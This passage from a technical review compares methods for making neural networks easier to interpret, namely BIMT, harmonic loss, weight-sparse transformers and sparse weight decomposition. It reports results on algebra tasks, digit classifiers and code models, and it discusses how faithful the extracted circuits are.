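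The clearer circuits can be less accurate. On a formula that requires computing one quantity before another, the average loss with BIMT was about 11 times the loss with no penalty, but accuracy stayed at 100% on the algebra tasks.

### What the drawings leave out

The drawings look sparser than the networks are, because each line's thickness is proportional to the weight's size relative to the largest weight in the same layer. A weight at 2% of the maximum is nearly invisible, but 50 such weights can together contribute as much as the largest weight. Thickness also can't be compared between layers, since each layer has its own scale.

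Setting the small weights to zero and remeasuring accuracy would show whether those weights matter. Liu and colleagues did this for a small regression problem, where BIMT gave a better trade-off between loss and the number of remaining weights than plain L1. They don't report this test for the algebra networks.

A more basic reason wiring reveals less about the algebra tasks is that their inputs are arbitrary labels. In the formula tasks, each input is a named variable, so a line from x₂ to a neuron shows which variable the neuron uses. An embedding neuron's meaning in the algebra tasks lies in its list of 59 or 24 values, so two networks with identical drawings could combine a and b differently if their neurons had different phases.

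A circuit can be explained incorrectly even when its parts are easy to find. Neither of Liu and colleagues' short explanations, majority voting for addition and a complete 3 × 3 matrix for permutations, fits the evidence well. Interpreting the permutation neurons also required group theory, as it does for ordinarily trained networks. The wiring details change with the random seed, so some of this work may need to be repeated for each new network.

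### A test with automated circuit discovery

Nainani used the digit-classifying networks mentioned earlier to test whether BIMT also helps software find circuits. The software looked for the neurons that detect closed loops or straight lines. To find loop detectors, it fed a network a 3, then replaced one neuron's activity with the value it had for an 8. If this moved the outputs closer to those for the 8, the neuron probably helped detect loops. The highest-ranking neurons in each layer formed the circuit.

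The logit difference measures how far the circuit's outputs are from those of the full network, so lower is better:

| Training | Loops: logit difference | Loops: sparsity | Lines: logit difference | Lines: sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 8.94 ± 1.98 | 0.864 | 7.12 ± 1.59 | 0.864 |
| Plain L1 | 2.34 ± 0.49 | 0.955 | 1.38 ± 0.27 | 0.956 |
| L1 and swaps | 1.95 ± 0.28 | 0.963 | 1.69 ± 0.38 | 0.958 |
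| L1 and length | 1.80 ± 0.29 | 0.982 | 1.47 ± 0.32 | 0.981 |
| BIMT | 1.27 ± 0.18 | 0.986 | 1.33 ± 0.30 | 0.984 |

BIMT has the best average in every column, but its advantage over plain L1 in logit difference is clear only for loops. For lines, the two are nearly tied. Even for loops, the practical difference was small. On the 3s and 8s, the BIMT circuit was 97.04% accurate and the plain L1 circuit was 96.08% accurate.

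The ranges in the table are 95% confidence intervals from resampling the images 50 times. Nainani trained only one network of each kind, so the intervals don't account for variation between training runs. The logit difference isn't adjusted for the overall size of a network's outputs, which could explain part of the gap between the unpenalized network and the others.

The sparsity column probably measures the networks more than the circuits. The search keeps a fixed number of neurons per layer, and the unpenalized network scored 0.864 on both tasks, so the higher scores probably reflect mostly weights that were already close to zero before the search.

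BIMT reduced search time by only about 2% compared with no penalty, although Nainani expected modules to narrow the search. Swaps raised memory use during training by almost half. Nainani didn't test whether anyone could explain the circuits more easily, and warns that making a network too sparse might force single neurons to respond to unrelated things.

*Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) applies BIMT's distance penalty to reinforcement learning. It also adds methods for extracting modules and working out what they do, so readers don't have to spot the modules themselves.

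### Harmonic loss on the same two tasks

Liu and Tegmark, two of BIMT's authors, later tried a different route to legibility. Baek, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Harmonic Loss Trains Interpretable AI Models*, changed how the network scores its answers. Each answer i has a learned point wᵢ, and its probability depends on the distance between that point and the network's final hidden activity x:

dᵢ = |wᵢ − x|,  pᵢ = (1/dᵢⁿ) / Σⱼ (1/dⱼⁿ).

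The algebra tasks used n = 1. The right answer's probability approaches 1 as x approaches that answer's point, so the weights don't have to grow without limit, unlike under ordinary cross-entropy.

Baek and colleagues trained networks with two hidden layers to add modulo 31. With harmonic loss, almost every run produced an embedding that was purely a two-dimensional circle. With the standard loss, the two largest principal components often showed no circle, or an approximate one that left much of the variance unexplained.

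This remaining variance may just be more circles, though they regard it as a failure of interpretability. Two components can hold only one circle, so an ordinary network with three equal circles would have two-thirds of its variance outside those components even if every part of the network were perfectly clean.

Harmonic loss may therefore change the features as well as tidy them. Standard training benefits from several frequencies because one alone barely separates the answers. Under harmonic loss, one circle of answers is enough if x lands close to the right point. We can't tell from a plot of the embedding whether the combining step also changes.

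The two-dimensional plot of the permutation results is clean but incomplete. Harmonic networks repeatedly arranged the 24 permutations of four objects in six clusters of four, each a coset of the subgroup containing the identity and the three double swaps. Features that are constant on these clusters can't distinguish the permutations within them, so the network must also use other features, which the plot doesn't show.

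*Rethinking the Harmonic Loss via Non-Euclidean Distance Layers* (Miller-Golub, Coil and colleagues, 2026) replaces the Euclidean distance in the harmonic loss with alternatives such as cosine distance and tests them on image and language models. For images, one of its measures of interpretability is the share of variance in the two largest principal components. This share is higher for more compact representations, so a network with three equal circles would score only one-third even if it were fully understood.

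### Sparse language models

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) applied a harsher form of sparsity to language models in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They trained transformers on Python code and set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero after every training step. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. Unlike BIMT, this method doesn't depend on neurons' positions or shrink the surviving weights.

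Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a string. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of model parts that could still do it when every other part was fixed at its average activity. These circuits were about 16 times smaller in a sparse model than in a dense model with the same overall loss.

The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, another distinguishes single from double marks, and an attention head carries that distinction to the end of the string. Experiments that altered the nodes' activity supported this explanation. Gao and colleagues interpreted three circuits this way, which they chose because the circuits looked simple. Each took about a day of work.

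One explanation also predicted a mistake. The circuit for closing nested lists averages a signal from the opening brackets over all the preceding text, so a long list should dilute the signal, and the full model did fail on long lists. A comparable test for the length-penalized addition network would be to predict exactly which pairs it gets wrong after losing module A.

In *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) mostly reproduced the smaller circuits but found that the search can produce circuits the model doesn't use. In one test, Drori searched for a circuit that does a nonsense task, following a male name with "is" and a female name with "when". The search found one with over 95% accuracy and about 30 nodes, compared with about ten for a real task, choosing "he" or "she". Other circuits failed on sentences the full model usually completed correctly.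 Drori blames the search method and draws no conclusion about sparse training itself.

BIMT avoids some of this risk on the algebra tasks because the whole network fits in one drawing, so researchers don't need a search to select a circuit. But a reader who ignores the faint lines is also pruning the network, without checking how that affects accuracy.

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) removed one weight at a time, had a language model write a rule for when the removal mattered, and checked the rule on new text. They found reliable rules for only 15% of the nonzero weights in Gao and colleagues' model. The fairest comparison, between two models with the same architecture, gave 9.6% for the sparse model and 1.5% for the dense one. These rules describe when a weight matters but don't explain what it computes.

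### Does sparse training reveal a dense network's mechanism?

A sparse network can be easy to explain without resembling the dense network that people wanted to understand. Gao and colleagues have some evidence that the two are similar. Sparse models and dense models of similar ability both failed on long nested lists, and sparse and dense models had difficulty predicting mostly the same tokens. Both findings are about outputs, and different mechanisms can produce the same outputs.

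In a more direct approach, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with "bridges" that translate each model's activity into the other's. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to choose the other mark. The effect was weaker in a second experiment, on predicting a colon or a new line. They call these results preliminary.

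Training pushed the bridged models to match, so their agreement doesn't show that a sparse network trained alone would find the dense network's mechanism. BIMT's loss also doesn't compare its network with an ordinary one. One could add bridges to BIMT and train a length-penalized network to match an ordinary one on modular addition. If the two matched at every layer with few active neurons, the sparse circuit would be a much better guide to the ordinary network's circuit.

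Comparing separately trained networks is harder. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of mechanistic interpretability, warns that some comparison tools can't distinguish a new feature from an old one that has rotated. This matters less for the algebra tasks, because mathematicians can list every possible frequency and irrep in advance.

Researchers can also start from the dense network's weights. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) approximates each weight matrix as the product of two sparse ones, W ≈ AB. Each unit between A and B has few incoming and outgoing connections, and researchers can remove it separately. The method needed less than 1% of the data that competing methods used to train replacements, and its circuits needed fewer connections for the same performance. The factored network matches the original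 except for the approximation error. The method also avoids training a sparse model, which Gao and colleagues estimate takes 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as training a dense model of similar ability.

Special training may not always be necessary. Arora, Wu and colleagues, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that the ordinary neurons of language models give as sparse a description as the features learned by sparse autoencoders, which are commonly used to untangle a network's activity. In modular addition, too, most hidden neurons in ordinarily trained networks have one main frequency. Much of the gain in legibility from BIMT on that task comes from lining up the embedding's rings with single neurons and leaving fewer neurons to examine.
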